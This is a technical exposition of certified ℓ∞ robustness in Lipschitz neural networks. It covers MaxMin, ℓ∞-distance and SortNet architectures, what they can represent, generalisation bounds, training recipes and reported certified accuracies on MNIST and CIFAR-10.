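Zhang and colleagues report that deep MaxMin networks are hard to train and that earlier work used no more than four layers. Anil and colleagues trained MNIST networks with three hidden layers of 1,024 units and an output layer. After every training step, they moved each row of weights to the nearest row whose absolute values sum to at most 1. If a row exceeds that limit, this projection shrinks all its weights by the same amount, stopping at zero, so (0.9, 0.5, 0.1) becomes (0.7, 0.3, 0).

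In the comparison by Zhang and colleagues, MaxMin classifies 97% of unaltered MNIST images correctly. Its certified accuracy is 79% at ε = 0.1 and 2% at ε = 0.3, while ordinary networks trained with interval bounds reach 97% and 92% at the same radii. Under attack, MaxMin's accuracy is 84% and 34%, so even a perfect certificate could cover at most 34% of images at ε = 0.3.

Zhang and colleagues take the 2% as a sign that shallow MaxMin networks are not expressive enough for real tasks. Their theorem alone does not establish this for MNIST. In the earlier example of images that differ in 100 of 784 pixels, the limit for a standard Lipschitz network was 0.064. For a four-layer MaxMin network, the limit is eight times as high, 0.51, which does not rule out certification at 0.3.

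The training objective is another possible explanation. Anil and colleagues used a loss that penalizes margins only when they fall below a target. For a network with Lipschitz constant K, the larger of their two targets was 0.3K, which certifies a radius of only 0.15. Certification at ε = 0.3 requires a margin of 0.6K, but raising a margin above 0.3K did not reduce the loss.

MaxMin is also the only method in the table with the same accuracy on unaltered images at both radii, so its two certified accuracies may come from a single network. Their meaning is somewhat uncertain because Anil and colleagues print the certification condition as a margin above Kε/2, but the correct threshold is 2Kε.

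The 79% at ε = 0.1 is harder to explain, since the larger target covers that radius and the result is still 18 points below interval-bound training. Optimization could account for some of this shortfall. In a separate test of ordinary accuracy on MNIST with the ℓ∞ constraint, Anil and colleagues found that FullSort had an error of 4.9% and MaxMin 2.3%. A FullSort network can compute anything that a MaxMin network of the same shape can, so its extra errors must come from how it trains or generalises. Larger groups remove the need for depth, but in this test they made the network harder to train well.

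## What ℓ∞-distance neurons can represent

Standard Lipschitz networks and MaxMin networks both start every layer with weighted sums, and the limit on row sums restricts what they can represent. In 2021, Zhang and colleagues dropped the weighted sum altogether. Their ℓ∞-distance neuron has a weight vector w and a bias b, and it outputs

u(x) = ‖x − w‖∞ + b = max_i |x_i − w_i| + b.

With w = (0.5, 0.1), b = 0 and x = (0.2, 0.9), the two coordinates differ from their weights by 0.3 and 0.8, so the neuron outputs the larger difference, 0.8. The output is smallest at x = w and rises from there like an upside-down pyramid. With a single input, the neuron computes |x − w| + b, so it represents the absolute value at its full slope of 1. The neuron is already nonlinear, so no separate activation follows it.

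### From one neuron to a classifier

The triangle inequality shows that the neuron is 1-Lipschitz under the ℓ∞ norm. For any inputs x and x′,

‖x − w‖∞ ≤ ‖x − x′‖∞ + ‖x′ − w‖∞,

so u(x) − u(x′) ≤ ‖x − x′‖∞. Swapping x and x′ gives the same bound in the other direction.

A layer consists of many such neurons with the same input. If no input coordinate changes by more than ε, no neuron's output does either, so the layer is 1-Lipschitz and a stack of layers is too. This holds for any real weights and biases, whereas a MaxMin network has to bring its weights back within the limit on row sums after every training step.

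Only the ℓ∞ norm guarantees that a layer of 1-Lipschitz neurons is itself 1-Lipschitz. A neuron that outputs the Euclidean distance ‖x − w‖2 is 1-Lipschitz under the ℓ2 norm, but a layer made of two copies of it is not, just as stacking two matrices can produce a matrix with a larger ℓ2 norm than either.

The last layer has one neuron per class. A small distance means a close match, so the classifier negates each output to get a score and predicts the class with the largest score. With a single layer and no biases, this amounts to storing one typical example per class and choosing the nearest. In a deeper network, the last layer makes this comparison on the outputs of the last hidden layer instead of the raw pixels. The Lipschitz constant is at most 1, so the certified radius is half the margin.

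### Why OR is no longer difficult

For inputs between 0 and 1, a neuron with w = 0 and b = 0 outputs max x_i. If the inputs can be as low as −5, setting every weight and the bias to −5 gives the same output, because |x_i + 5| − 5 = x_i. One neuron can therefore represent the OR of d inputs with a certified radius of 1/2 for any d, whereas a standard Lipschitz network of any size can certify a radius of at most 1/(2d).

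Over the d pairs of inputs in the proof of that limit, the output of a standard Lipschitz network changes by at most 1 in total, while the distance neuron's output changes by d in total. A weighted sum must divide a total weight of 1 among its inputs in the same way for every x. A distance neuron has full slope in the coordinate furthest from its weight and zero slope in the others. Which coordinate is furthest depends on x, so every coordinate can have full slope somewhere.

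In their 2022 paper, Zhang and colleagues extended this to an OR gate that accepts negated inputs. Its bias is −1, and each input gets one of three weights:

- −1 if the input appears as it is
- 2 if it appears negated
- 1/2 if the gate should ignore it.

For a Boolean input x_i, the distance |x_i + 1| is 2 if the condition x_i = 1 holds and 1 otherwise. The distance |x_i − 2| is 2 if the condition x_i = 0 holds and 1 otherwise. The distance |x_i − 1/2| is always 1/2, so it is never the largest. So the largest distance is 2 if at least one of the conditions holds and 1 if none does, and subtracting 1 gives their OR.

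With four inputs, for example, the weights (−1, 1/2, 2, 1/2) represent "x_1 or not x_3". The input (0, 1, 1, 0) gives the distances 1, 1/2, 1 and 1/2, so the output is 0. Changing x_3 to 0 raises the third distance to 2 and the output to 1.

A single neuron cannot compute the AND of two inputs. AND requires the output at (1, 1) to be larger than the outputs at (1, 0) and (0, 1), but the output at (1, 1) depends only on the coordinate further from its weight. If this is the first coordinate, the output at (1, 0) is at least as large, and if it is the second, the output at (0, 1) is at least as large. Two layers are enough to compute AND, because one neuron can compute "not x_1 or not x_2" and a neuron in the next layer can negate the result.

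### XOR in two layers

The exclusive or (XOR) of two inputs is 1 if exactly one of them is 1. It is the two-input case of parity, so no standard Lipschitz network can certify a radius above 1/4 at all four Boolean inputs. A distance network needs two hidden neurons, with weights (2, −1) and (−1, 2), and an output neuron with weights (2, 2). Every bias is −1:

h_1 = max(|x_1 − 2|, |x_2 + 1|) − 1,

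h_2 = max(|x_1 + 1|, |x_2 − 2|) − 1,

f = max(|h_1 − 2|, |h_2 − 2|) − 1.

The neuron h_1 computes "not x_1 or x_2", which is 0 only at (1, 0). The neuron h_2 computes "x_1 or not x_2", which is 0 only at (0, 1). The output neuron computes "not h_1 or not h_2".

| Input | h_1 | h_2 | f |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 2 − 1 = 1 | 2 − 1 = 1 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| (1, 0) | 1 − 1 = 0 | 2 − 1 = 1 | 2 − 1 = 1 |
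| (0, 1) | 2 − 1 = 1 | 1 − 1 = 0 | 2 − 1 = 1 |
| (1, 1) | 2 − 1 = 1 | 2 − 1 = 1 | 1 − 1 = 0 |

Suppose the classifier predicts 1 when f is above 1/2. At each of the four inputs, f differs from this threshold by 1/2. Since f is 1-Lipschitz, the certified radius is 1/2, the largest possible on Boolean inputs.

Inside the unit square, h_1 is the ℓ∞ distance from x to (1, 0), and h_2 is the distance from x to (0, 1). The output f is therefore 1 minus the distance to the nearer of these points. At (0.9, 0.2), for instance, h_1 = 0.2 and h_2 = 0.9, so f = 0.8. The network is a version of the nearest-neighbour classifier described earlier.

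### Every Boolean function and every order statistic

Zhang and colleagues proved that a two-layer distance network can represent any Boolean function exactly. Like the construction for MaxMin networks, the proof starts with the function in disjunctive normal form, which is an OR of ANDs. Each AND combines inputs and negated inputs, and may leave some inputs out.

Each hidden neuron computes the negation of one term, and this negation is an OR. The output neuron's weights all equal 2, so it computes the OR of the negated hidden values, which is the OR of the terms. The constant function 0 has no terms, so it is represented by a separate small network. The output is 0 or 1 at every Boolean input, so the certified radius is always 1/2.

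The majority of three inputs is an OR of three terms: x_1 AND x_2, x_1 AND x_3, and x_2 AND x_3. A two-layer network of ℓ∞-distance neurons computes it with hidden weights (2, 2, 1/2), (2, 1/2, 2) and (1/2, 2, 2), output weights (2, 2, 2), and every bias equal to −1. A standard Lipschitz network can certify an ℓ∞ radius of at most 1/6 for this function.

The same network computes the median of any three numbers between 0 and 1. For these inputs, the first hidden neuron outputs max(1 − x_1, 1 − x_2), which equals 1 − min(x_1, x_2), and the other two do the same for the other two pairs. The network outputs the largest of the three pairwise minima, which is the median. For (0.2, 0.9, 0.5), the minima are 0.2, 0.2 and 0.5, so the output is 0.5.

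This works for every order statistic because of the identity

x_(k) = the maximum, over all sets S of k coordinates, of min_{i in S} x_i.

The smallest member of any set of k coordinates is at most x_(k), the k-th largest coordinate, and it equals x_(k) when the set contains the k largest coordinates. A two-layer distance network with one hidden neuron for each set can represent x_(k) exactly on any bounded region, though regions other than the unit cube require larger weights and biases. Depth therefore doesn't have to grow with the number of inputs, whereas it does for MaxMin networks.

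### The cost in width

The construction for x_(k) needs one hidden neuron for each set of k coordinates, or C(d, k) neurons in total. For the median, this total is about C(d, d/2), which is 252 for ten inputs, 184,756 for twenty and about 3 × 10²³⁴ for 784.

Zhang and colleagues cite a result that no disjunctive normal form with polynomially many terms can approximate majority. A short argument, not from their paper, shows that two-layer distance networks also need more than polynomially many neurons to represent majority. Suppose d is even and greater than 2, and the network's output exceeds some threshold exactly when at least half of the inputs are 1.

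1. The output exceeds the threshold when some hidden value lies far enough above or below its weight.
2. A hidden value is a maximum, so it exceeds a given level as soon as one input is far enough from its weight. No single input can decide a majority, so this never pushes the output over the threshold.
3. A hidden value falls below a given level only if every input is close enough to its weight. For Boolean inputs, this condition is an AND of inputs and negated inputs. The network therefore computes an OR of such ANDs, with at most one per hidden neuron.
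4. Take an input with exactly d/2 ones. An AND that is true there must include all of these ones. Otherwise, switching off a missing one would leave the AND true without a majority. Two different inputs with d/2 ones therefore need different ANDs, and there are C(d, d/2) such inputs.

Deeper networks can compute the median with far fewer neurons. Zhang and colleagues point out that a distance network of polynomial size can do so by sorting its inputs. One neuron can output max(a, b) and another max(−a, −b), which is −min(a, b). The next layer can take any value with either sign, so each round of comparisons in a sorting network needs only one layer. For 1,024 inputs, Batcher's sorting network gives 55 layers with about 56,000 neurons in total, whereas a two-layer network would need more than 10³⁰⁶ neurons.

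Parity benefits even more. Its disjunctive normal form needs 2^(d−1) terms because each term must include all d inputs. A tree of the XOR networks above computes the parity of 1,024 inputs in 20 layers with 3,069 neurons.

### Approximating every 1-Lipschitz function

Zhang and colleagues proved in 2021 that distance networks are universal. For any function g that is 1-Lipschitz under the ℓ∞ norm on a bounded region, and any error ε > 0, some distance network stays within ε of g throughout the region. The network needs at most d + 2 neurons per layer, but the theorem puts no limit on its depth.

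The usual proof for narrow ReLU networks adds up many small bumps, but a sum of functions can exceed the Lipschitz bound that each one satisfies. Zhang and colleagues instead take the maximum of pyramid-shaped functions, which preserves the bound.

1. Place a grid of points z with spacing ε/2 over the region.
2. For each z, take the pyramid g(z) − ‖x − z‖∞, which has height g(z) at z and falls away at slope 1. Because g is 1-Lipschitz, it never falls faster than the pyramid, so the pyramid lies on or below g everywhere.
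3. Every x has a grid point z within ε/2. There g(x) is at most g(z) + ε/2, and the pyramid at x is at least g(z) − ε/2. The maximum of all the pyramids is therefore at most ε below g.

The network stays narrow because, in each layer, d neurons copy the input forward, one builds the current pyramid, and one stores the maximum of the pyramids so far. Each pyramid takes about 2d layers. For two inputs between 0 and 1 and ε = 0.1, the grid has 441 points and the network has about 1,800 layers of four neurons.

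The same maximum fits into two layers if the width is unlimited. Each hidden neuron computes the distance from the input x to one grid point z. The output neuron has the weight c + g(z) for that distance and a bias of −c, where c is a large constant, so it outputs the largest value of g(z) − ‖x − z‖∞ over all grid points. Two-layer distance networks are therefore universal for any number of inputs.

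In both versions, the number of pyramids grows exponentially with d. With 784 inputs and ε = 0.1, the grid has 21⁷⁸⁴ points, a number with more than 1,000 digits. The number is this large because the construction is meant to approximate every 1-Lipschitz function. *A Closed-Form Formula for Consistent Lipschitz Regression on Metric Spaces* (Hong, Ghoukasian and Kratsios, 2026) studies the McShane–Whitney formulas, which give the lowest and highest L-Lipschitz functions through a set of known points. For L = 1, the lowest is the maximum of pyramids. The paper uses the midpoint of the two functions, whose error is at most proportional to N^(−1/d) when the N known points are well chosen. Halving this bound takes 2^d times as many points.

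Hong and colleagues also prove a similar requirement for every class of L-Lipschitz functions, whatever neurons the network uses. If the class can approximate all bounded L-Lipschitz functions to within ε, it must be able to produce every assignment of two labels to some set of about (L/ε)^d points, with a margin of order ε.

An ordinary ReLU network can compute the formula exactly under the ℓ∞ norm, with a number of nonzero parameters proportional to N. But the layer-by-layer bound computed from its weights does not show that the function is L-Lipschitz, because it overestimates the Lipschitz constant of every ReLU comparison, as it did for the maximum of two numbers. The distance network adds a Lipschitz certificate that holds for any weights.

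### Functions that distance networks can only approximate

A network of ℓ∞-distance neurons cannot exactly compute the average of two input coordinates, although a single neuron in a standard Lipschitz network can. Near almost every input, a distance neuron's output equals one of its input coordinates, or the negative of one, plus a constant. The same is then true of the whole network, at any depth. Maxima, absolute values and order statistics have this form, but the average does not.

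A distance network can only approximate the average of two inputs with a fine zigzag or staircase. As x_1 increases with x_2 fixed, the average rises with slope 1/2, while the network's slope is always −1, 0 or 1. The slopes differ by at least 1/2, so each straight piece can stay within ε of the average over a length of at most 4ε. With ε = 0.01, the network needs at least 25 pieces to cover x_1 from 0 to 1. A distance network also can't be constant on any region. Zhang and colleagues' 2022 architecture reintroduces weighted sums alongside order statistics, which they say represents certain functions more effectively.

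### How well a distance network generalises

The theorems so far concern which functions suitable weights can produce. Zhang and colleagues also bounded the error of a distance network on new data. They consider two classes labelled y = 1 and y = −1, and a network g with one output whose sign is the prediction. The robust test error at radius r is the probability that some perturbation of size at most r makes the prediction wrong on a new example. For M layers of width W, with W at least the number of inputs, and n training examples, this error is with high probability at most the sum of three parts:

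- the share of training examples for which y · g(x) is at most r + δ
- a term that grows as MW²/(δ√n), up to logarithmic factors
- smaller terms that shrink roughly as 1/√n.

The bound holds for every δ between 0 and 1. A larger δ reduces the second part but requires larger training margins.

The proof reduces robust error to ordinary error. Because g is 1-Lipschitz, no perturbation of size r can change the prediction on an example where y · g(x) exceeds r, so the proof only needs to bound the share of new examples where it does not. Standard theory bounds this share in terms of the VC dimension, the largest number of points that an architecture can label in every possible way. Zhang and colleagues replace each distance neuron with a small ReLU network and find that the VC dimension is at most about M²W⁴, up to logarithmic factors.

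They call the bound dimension-free, in contrast to earlier bounds for general Lipschitz functions, which shrink only as n^(−1/d). But the bound still depends on the number of inputs through the condition on W. Their MNIST network has five layers, with hidden layers of 5,120 neurons, and MNIST has 60,000 training images. The second part of the bound is then about 500,000 before constants and logarithmic factors, far above the maximum possible error rate of 1. The bound gives a reason to aim for large training margins but doesn't predict how this network will perform.

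The VC dimension also limits how much depth can reduce the network size needed. An architecture that can represent every Boolean function of d inputs can label all 2^d Boolean vectors in every possible way, so its VC dimension is at least 2^d. MW² must therefore be at least about 2^(d/2), again up to logarithmic factors. Extra layers let small networks represent the median and parity, but no distance-network architecture of realistic size can represent every Boolean function of 784 inputs.

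### Representing a function and learning it

Hong and colleagues separate the error of a trained network into three parts. Approximation error remains even with the best possible weights, and the representation theorems concern only this part. Statistical error comes from a limited number of training examples. Optimization error comes from training failing to find the best weights for those examples.

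Their own method removes the optimization error by computing the function directly from the data. It averages nearby labels to reduce noise, then applies the midpoint formula. The number of examples it needs to learn an arbitrary 1-Lipschitz function to accuracy ε grows as ε^(−(s+2)), up to a logarithmic factor, where s measures the dimension of the set that the inputs occupy. For images, s may be far below the number of pixels, but even s = 20 and ε = 0.1 require on the order of 10²² examples. A network that learns from 50,000 images can succeed only if the function it must learn is much simpler than a typical 1-Lipschitz function.

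Distance networks also have a large optimization error under ordinary training, partly because each neuron passes a gradient to only one of its weights at a time. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, the same six-layer architecture had a certified accuracy of 7.02% with ordinary training and 33.30% after Zhang and colleagues changed the training procedure.

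## Training distance and sorting networks, and the certified accuracy they reach

Distance networks are hard to train because of the same maximum that makes them expressive. A neuron outputs the largest of the differences |x_i − w_i|, so a small change in any weight other than the one giving that largest difference has no effect. In the earlier example with w = (0.5, 0.1) and x = (0.2, 0.9), the output has derivative 0 with respect to the first weight and −1 with respect to the second. Gradient descent moves each weight in proportion to its derivative, so training on this input changes only the second weight.

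In a deep network, very few weights receive a gradient. The CIFAR-10 network that Zhang and colleagues trained has six layers, 5,120 neurons in each hidden layer and about 121 million weights. Their loss depends on the scores of the correct class and its strongest rival. Each score depends locally on one neuron in the previous layer, which depends on one neuron in the layer before that, and so on. One image therefore produces a gradient for at most 12 weights, two per layer. An epoch, which is one pass through the 50,000 training images, reaches at most 600,000 weights, or 0.5% of the total. This count ignores normalization, but it is consistent with their observation that fewer than 1% of the parameters changed in an epoch when they trained the network directly.

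### The 2021 recipe

Their main remedy was to train a smoother network and turn it gradually into a distance network. The smoother neuron outputs

‖x − w‖_p + b = (Σ_i |x_i − w_i|^p)^(1/p) + b.

When p = 2, this is the Euclidean distance. As p grows, the largest difference dominates the sum, and in the limit the neuron computes the ℓ∞ distance. For finite p, the derivative with respect to w_i has size (|x_i − w_i| / ‖x − w‖_p)^(p−1), so every weight that differs from its input has a nonzero gradient.

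Suppose the two differences are 0.6 and 0.8. At p = 8, the derivatives have sizes 0.12 and 0.92, so training changes both weights. At p = 64, the first derivative is only about 10⁻⁸.

On CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues kept p at 8 for 100 epochs, raised it exponentially to 1,000 over the next 650, doubling it about every 93 epochs, and trained with p = ∞ for the last 50. The finished network is a true distance network, so its certificate is valid however training went. This smoothing alone raised certified accuracy at ε = 8/255 from 7.02% to 32.56%.

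Optimizer settings matter more than usual here. They trained with Adam, which divides each weight's average gradient by its recent size plus a small constant. If the gradient of 10⁻⁸ in the example stays the same, the usual constant of 10⁻⁸ roughly halves the step, while their constant of 10⁻¹⁰ hardly affects it. The smaller constant lets Adam keep moving weights whose gradients have almost vanished. They also gave less weight to older gradients, because the function changes as p rises.

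Another obstacle is that distances are never negative, so the outputs drift upwards from layer to layer. With random Gaussian weights and an input of zeros, the first layer's outputs average about √(2 ln d), which is roughly 4 for this network. Ordinary batch normalization subtracts each unit's mean output over the batch and divides by the standard deviation, but the division can raise the Lipschitz constant, so Zhang and colleagues only subtract the mean. After training, a fixed running average replaces the batch mean and acts as the unit's bias.

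Deeper networks also reached lower accuracy on the training data. With Gaussian initial weights, training accuracy fell from 63.8% with seven layers to 58.7% with ten. Initializing each square layer to nearly copy its input solved this. If neuron j has the weight −10 for input j and small random weights elsewhere, the largest difference is usually |x_j + 10|, so the neuron outputs x_j + 10, and subtracting the mean removes the 10. With this initialization, the ten-layer network reached 68.8% on the training data, although its test accuracy of 57.2% was barely better than that of much shallower networks.

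Weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero to limit overfitting, also had to change. The standard version, which shrinks every weight by the same proportion, reduced certified accuracy from 32.71% to 29.01%. A version based on the ℓp norm, which acts mainly on the largest weights in each neuron, raised it to 33.30%.

The loss was the hinge loss,

max{θ − margin, 0},

where the margin is negative for a misclassified image. It penalizes every image whose margin is below the threshold θ. Certification at 8/255 requires a margin above 16/255, but the best results came with θ = 80/255. This five-fold excess later turned out to be a symptom of a flaw in the recipe.

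### A small perceptron on top

Zhang and colleagues also tried replacing the last distance layer with an ordinary two-layer perceptron with 512 hidden units. The remaining distance layers extract features, and because they are 1-Lipschitz, a perturbation of size ε in the image changes no feature by more than ε. Interval bound propagation starts from the interval of ±ε around each feature and computes lower and upper bounds for every unit of the perceptron. Both the certificate and the training loss use these bounds.

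The perceptron's weights have no limit on their row sums, so it can amplify differences between features that the 1-Lipschitz layers had to keep small. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, certified accuracy rose from 33.30% to 35.42%, but accuracy on unaltered images fell from 56.80% to 50.80%. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of clothing, certified accuracy at ε = 0.1 rose from 77.48% to 79.23%, and accuracy on unaltered images did not fall.

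With this addition, the certificate is no longer just half the margin, so distance networks lose part of their appeal. A more image-specific design did not help either. A convolutional distance network, in which each neuron takes a small patch as input, reached 34.30% certified accuracy with a perceptron on top. This is slightly worse than the fully connected version, and it takes more than four times the computation per image.

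### The Lipschitz constant during training

The need for a perceptron raised the question of whether distance networks themselves were too limited. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *Boosting the Certified Robustness of L-infinity Distance Nets*, showed that distance networks can classify the training data robustly on their own. If images of different classes are at least 2r apart, a two-layer distance network with one hidden neuron per training image can compute the nearest-neighbour scores described earlier, which certifies every training image at radius r. For CIFAR-10, r is 0.106, or 27/255, well above 8/255.

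They also spread this construction over several layers. With six layers and 50,000 images, it needs about 16,000 neurons per hidden layer, roughly three times the width of the network they trained. This result doesn't cover accuracy on new images, but it suggests that poor results on the training images come from a failure of optimization.

The training results were poor. After training with the 2021 recipe, only 1.62% of the CIFAR-10 training images had a margin above θ. Extending training to 4,000 epochs left the share below 2.5%. Lowering θ towards the 16/255 that certification requires reduced certified accuracy on the training images too, which would be unexpected if the network were only overfitting.

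The cause lies in the smoothed neurons. The distance network is 1-Lipschitz, but the network with finite p is not. For a neuron with d inputs,

|‖x − w‖_p − ‖x′ − w‖_p| ≤ ‖x − x′‖_p ≤ d^(1/p) · ‖x − x′‖∞.

The first step is the triangle inequality. The second holds because each of the d terms in ‖x − x′‖_p^p is at most ‖x − x′‖∞^p. The neuron reaches this bound when all its differences are equal and grow together. For example, with two differences of 0.5 and p = 8, raising both by 0.1 raises the output by 0.109, which is 2^(1/8) times the change in the input.

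With thousands of inputs and several layers, the excess becomes large. At p = 8, the first layer has 3,072 inputs and a constant of at most 3,072^(1/8) ≈ 2.73. Each of the other five layers has 5,120 inputs and a constant of at most 5,120^(1/8) ≈ 2.91. The bound for the network is the product, 2.73 × 2.91⁵ ≈ 568. The same calculation for larger values of p shows how quickly it falls:

| p | Bound on the network's ℓ∞ Lipschitz constant |
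|---|---|
| 8 | 568 |
| 16 | 24 |
| 32 | 4.9 |
| 64 | 2.2 |
| 1,000 | 1.05 |

A product of layer constants can greatly overestimate a network's Lipschitz constant, as the ℓ2 examples showed. Zhang and colleagues therefore took trained distance networks, set p back to 8 and searched for the perturbation of size 1/255 that moved each test image's scores most. The scores moved on average 123.5 times as far as the input, and up to 168.4 times. The average is only about a fifth of the bound of 568, though they describe these values as close to it. The weights also came from the end of training, when p was no longer 8. Still, the measurement shows that the smoothed network is very far from 1-Lipschitz around real images.

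The hinge loss is based on the assumption that an image is safe once its margin exceeds θ. At p = 8, where the Lipschitz constant is 568, a margin of 80/255 guarantees a radius of only 0.07 of one colour level, but the loss is already zero, so training stops increasing the margin. As p rises, the scores become less sensitive to the input and the margins collapse. By then the gradients are sparse, and training cannot repair the network. Raising θ keeps the early training going for longer, which explains why the best threshold was so large.

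It also creates a new problem: if nearly every margin is below θ, the loss is θ minus the average margin, and ε no longer matters. Two images with margins of 60/255 and −20/255 then give the same loss as two images with margins of 20/255 each. At ε = 8/255, the network certifies only one image in the first case but both in the second.

### A loss that changes as p grows

Zhang and colleagues kept the smoothing and changed the loss for a single image to

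λ · CE(s · g(x), y) + min{max{1 − margin/θ, 0}, 1},

where g(x) is the vector of scores and y is the correct class.

Here CE is the cross-entropy loss, log Σ_i exp(z_i) − z_y for scores z. Unlike the hinge loss, it always decreases as the margin grows, though more and more slowly, so it still favors larger margins while p is small and margins are easy to inflate. The learned scale s is needed because a 1-Lipschitz network cannot enlarge its scores to suit the cross-entropy. Multiplying all scores by s changes no prediction, and s is dropped after training.

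The second term is a hinge loss capped at 1. It is 0 for a margin above θ, 1 for any misclassified image, and linear in between. With θ = 48/255, a margin of 24/255 gives a loss of 0.5. Because the term is flat for misclassified images, they contribute no gradient to it, and the late stage of training concentrates on images that the network might be able to certify. The term is therefore much closer to measuring certified accuracy than the ordinary hinge loss is.

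The weight λ shifts the emphasis from the first term to the second. For ε = 8/255, λ starts at 0.1, decays exponentially to 0.0005 as p rises, and is 0 during the final epochs.

In a comparison of losses on the same architecture, neither ingredient was enough without the other:

| Loss | Accuracy on unaltered images | Certified accuracy at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Hinge | 56.80% | 33.30% |
| Cross-entropy | 55.58% | 33.23% |
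| Cross-entropy, correct score reduced by 32/255 | 53.37% | 34.91% |
| Cross-entropy plus clipped hinge, λ fixed at 0.02 | 53.51% | 39.24% |
| Cross-entropy plus clipped hinge, λ decaying | 54.30% | 40.06% |

The clipped hinge alone gave 10%, the accuracy of random guessing among ten classes, because its gradient is zero for every image that the untrained network gets wrong. A very small fixed λ was unstable for the same reason. At λ = 0.005, certified accuracy had a standard deviation of 2.64 points over five runs. When λ decayed during training, all 20 tested combinations of start and end values gave more than 39%.

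The final network trained for 1,300 epochs, compared with 800 in the original recipe. Training with the new loss for 800 epochs gave 39.61% certified accuracy, so the longer training accounts for less than half a point of the gain. The gain grew with the radius, from about 3 points at 2/255 (50.94% to 54.12%) to almost 10 at 16/255 (19.28% to 29.04%). The plain distance network now outperformed the version with a perceptron, although the perceptron had seemed necessary a year earlier.

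### SortNet

A distance neuron uses the largest difference and discards the rest. In their 2022 paper on Boolean functions, Zhang and colleagues proposed SortNet, whose neurons can use all the order statistics. Neuron k in layer l computes

x_k⁽ˡ⁾ = wᵀ sort(σ(x⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾ + b)), with Σ_i |w_i| ≤ 1.

Each neuron has its own weights w and bias vector b, with one bias per input. It shifts the inputs by b, applies a 1-Lipschitz activation σ to each, sorts the results from largest to smallest and takes their sum with weights w. None of these steps can increase the ℓ∞ distance between two inputs, so the network is 1-Lipschitz.

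The weights have the same limit as in a standard Lipschitz network, but they belong to ranks instead of fixed coordinates. A neuron with all its weight on the first rank responds fully to whichever input is largest. Standard networks are limited on OR because they divide their response among the inputs, which this neuron avoids.

A sorting neuron becomes a distance neuron with weights v when w = (1, 0, …, 0), σ is the absolute value, and b = −v. It then outputs max |x_i − v_i|. The distance neuron's bias becomes part of the next layer's b.

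Every GroupSort network on a bounded region has an equivalent SortNet of the same shape. This SortNet uses σ(x) = x and large biases, which keep the groups apart during a full sort, as in the earlier FullSort construction. The vector w serves as a row of the next weight matrix, and later biases cancel the large ones.

SortNet also has an advantage over GroupSort in that each neuron can control the order of its own inputs. It can give an input a large positive bias to place it first, or a large negative bias to place it last and ignore it with a zero weight. In GroupSort, all the neurons that read a layer receive the same sorted groups, so shifting a value to suit one neuron can disturb the others.

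### A random mask in place of sorting

The price of this freedom is that each neuron needs its own sort. A layer with 5,120 neurons and 5,120 inputs would have to sort 5,120 different lists for every image. Zhang and colleagues avoid this during training by fixing the weights to a geometric sequence,

w_i = (1 − ρ)ρ^(i−1), with 0 ≤ ρ < 1.

These weights sum to 1 − ρ^d, which is below the limit of 1 when ρ > 0 and equal to it when ρ = 0. When ρ = 0, only the maximum counts, and taking σ to be the absolute value gives a distance network. With ρ = 0.5, the first ten ranks carry 99.9% of the weight.

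For such weights, wᵀ sort(z) is the expected maximum of a randomly masked z, provided the entries z_1, …, z_d are nonnegative, which the absolute value ensures. The mask keeps each entry independently with probability 1 − ρ and replaces the rest with 0. The k-th largest entry, z_(k), is the maximum if the mask keeps it, which has probability 1 − ρ, and drops the k − 1 larger ones, which has probability ρ^(k−1). It therefore contributes (1 − ρ)ρ^(k−1) z_(k) to the expected value. If the mask drops every entry, the maximum is 0 and contributes nothing. Summing over k gives wᵀ sort(z).

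Take the numbers 0.2, 0.8 and 0.6 with ρ = 0.5. In sorted order they are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2, and their weights are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, so the neuron should output

0.5 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.6 + 0.125 × 0.2 = 0.575.

The eight possible masks are equally likely and fall into four cases:

| What the mask keeps | Probability | Largest result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8, with or without the others | 1/2 | 0.8 |
| 0.6 but not 0.8 | 1/4 | 0.6 |
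| Only 0.2 | 1/8 | 0.2 |
| Nothing | 1/8 | 0 |

The average is 0.4 + 0.15 + 0.025 + 0 = 0.575.

The estimate is unbiased for one neuron with fixed inputs, but not for a deep network. A second-layer neuron receives noisy inputs, and the average of a maximum of noisy numbers is at least the maximum of their averages. The masked network therefore tends to overestimate the second layer's outputs. The overestimate affects training but not the guarantee, because the network with exact sorting is 1-Lipschitz for any values of its bias parameters.

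The masks reduce the computation needed for training, because each maximum is taken over only a share 1 − ρ of the inputs. They may also help by spreading gradients across more weights over time, since each mask passes a gradient to a single coordinate but different masks select different coordinates. Zhang and colleagues compare the masks to dropout, which disables random units during training to reduce overfitting.

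### What fixing ρ gives up

Zhang and colleagues argue that the practical version of SortNet is expressive enough because it contains distance networks, but it contains them only when ρ = 0. For a fixed ρ above 0, a short calculation not given in their paper shows that a milder form of the limit on OR remains.

If only one input changes, and it changes by 1, a first-layer neuron changes by at most the largest weight, 1 − ρ, and later layers cannot enlarge the change. Switching on one input of an OR therefore moves each of the two class scores by at most 1 − ρ and their gap by at most 2(1 − ρ). By the same steps as before, the certified radius is at most (1 − ρ)/2.

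One neuron with zero biases and the absolute value reaches this limit. It outputs 0 when all inputs are 0, and at least 1 − ρ when any input is 1. With ρ = 0.5, the certified radius is 0.25, half the radius a distance network certifies. The network cannot copy one coordinate with slope 1, so it is not a universal approximator of 1-Lipschitz functions.

The loss of slope does not grow with the number of inputs d, whereas the limit of 1/(2d) for standard networks shrinks as d grows. The loss matters most when a single pixel decides the label. If m inputs switch on together, the neuron's output can change by 1 − ρ^m, which is close to 1 after a few pixels, so losing some slope on single pixels probably matters little for photographs.

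Using the other order statistics helped in practice. Zhang and colleagues varied ρ on CIFAR-10 under the same training procedure and found that raising it above 0 greatly increased certified accuracy. They chose ρ by cross-validation and left learning a separate ρ for each neuron to later work.

### Certified accuracy on small images

The SortNets have the same number of layers and neurons as the distance networks, so the comparison is fairly direct. Each cell below gives accuracy on unaltered images followed by certified accuracy, in percent. The perceptron versions use interval bounds for their last two layers.

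| Network | MNIST, ε = 0.1 | MNIST, ε = 0.3 | CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance, hinge loss | 98.66 / 97.73 | 98.54 / 92.64 | 60.33 / 50.94 | 56.80 / 33.30 |
| Distance + perceptron | 98.86 / 97.60 | 98.56 / 93.09 | 65.62 / 51.05 | 50.80 / 35.42 |
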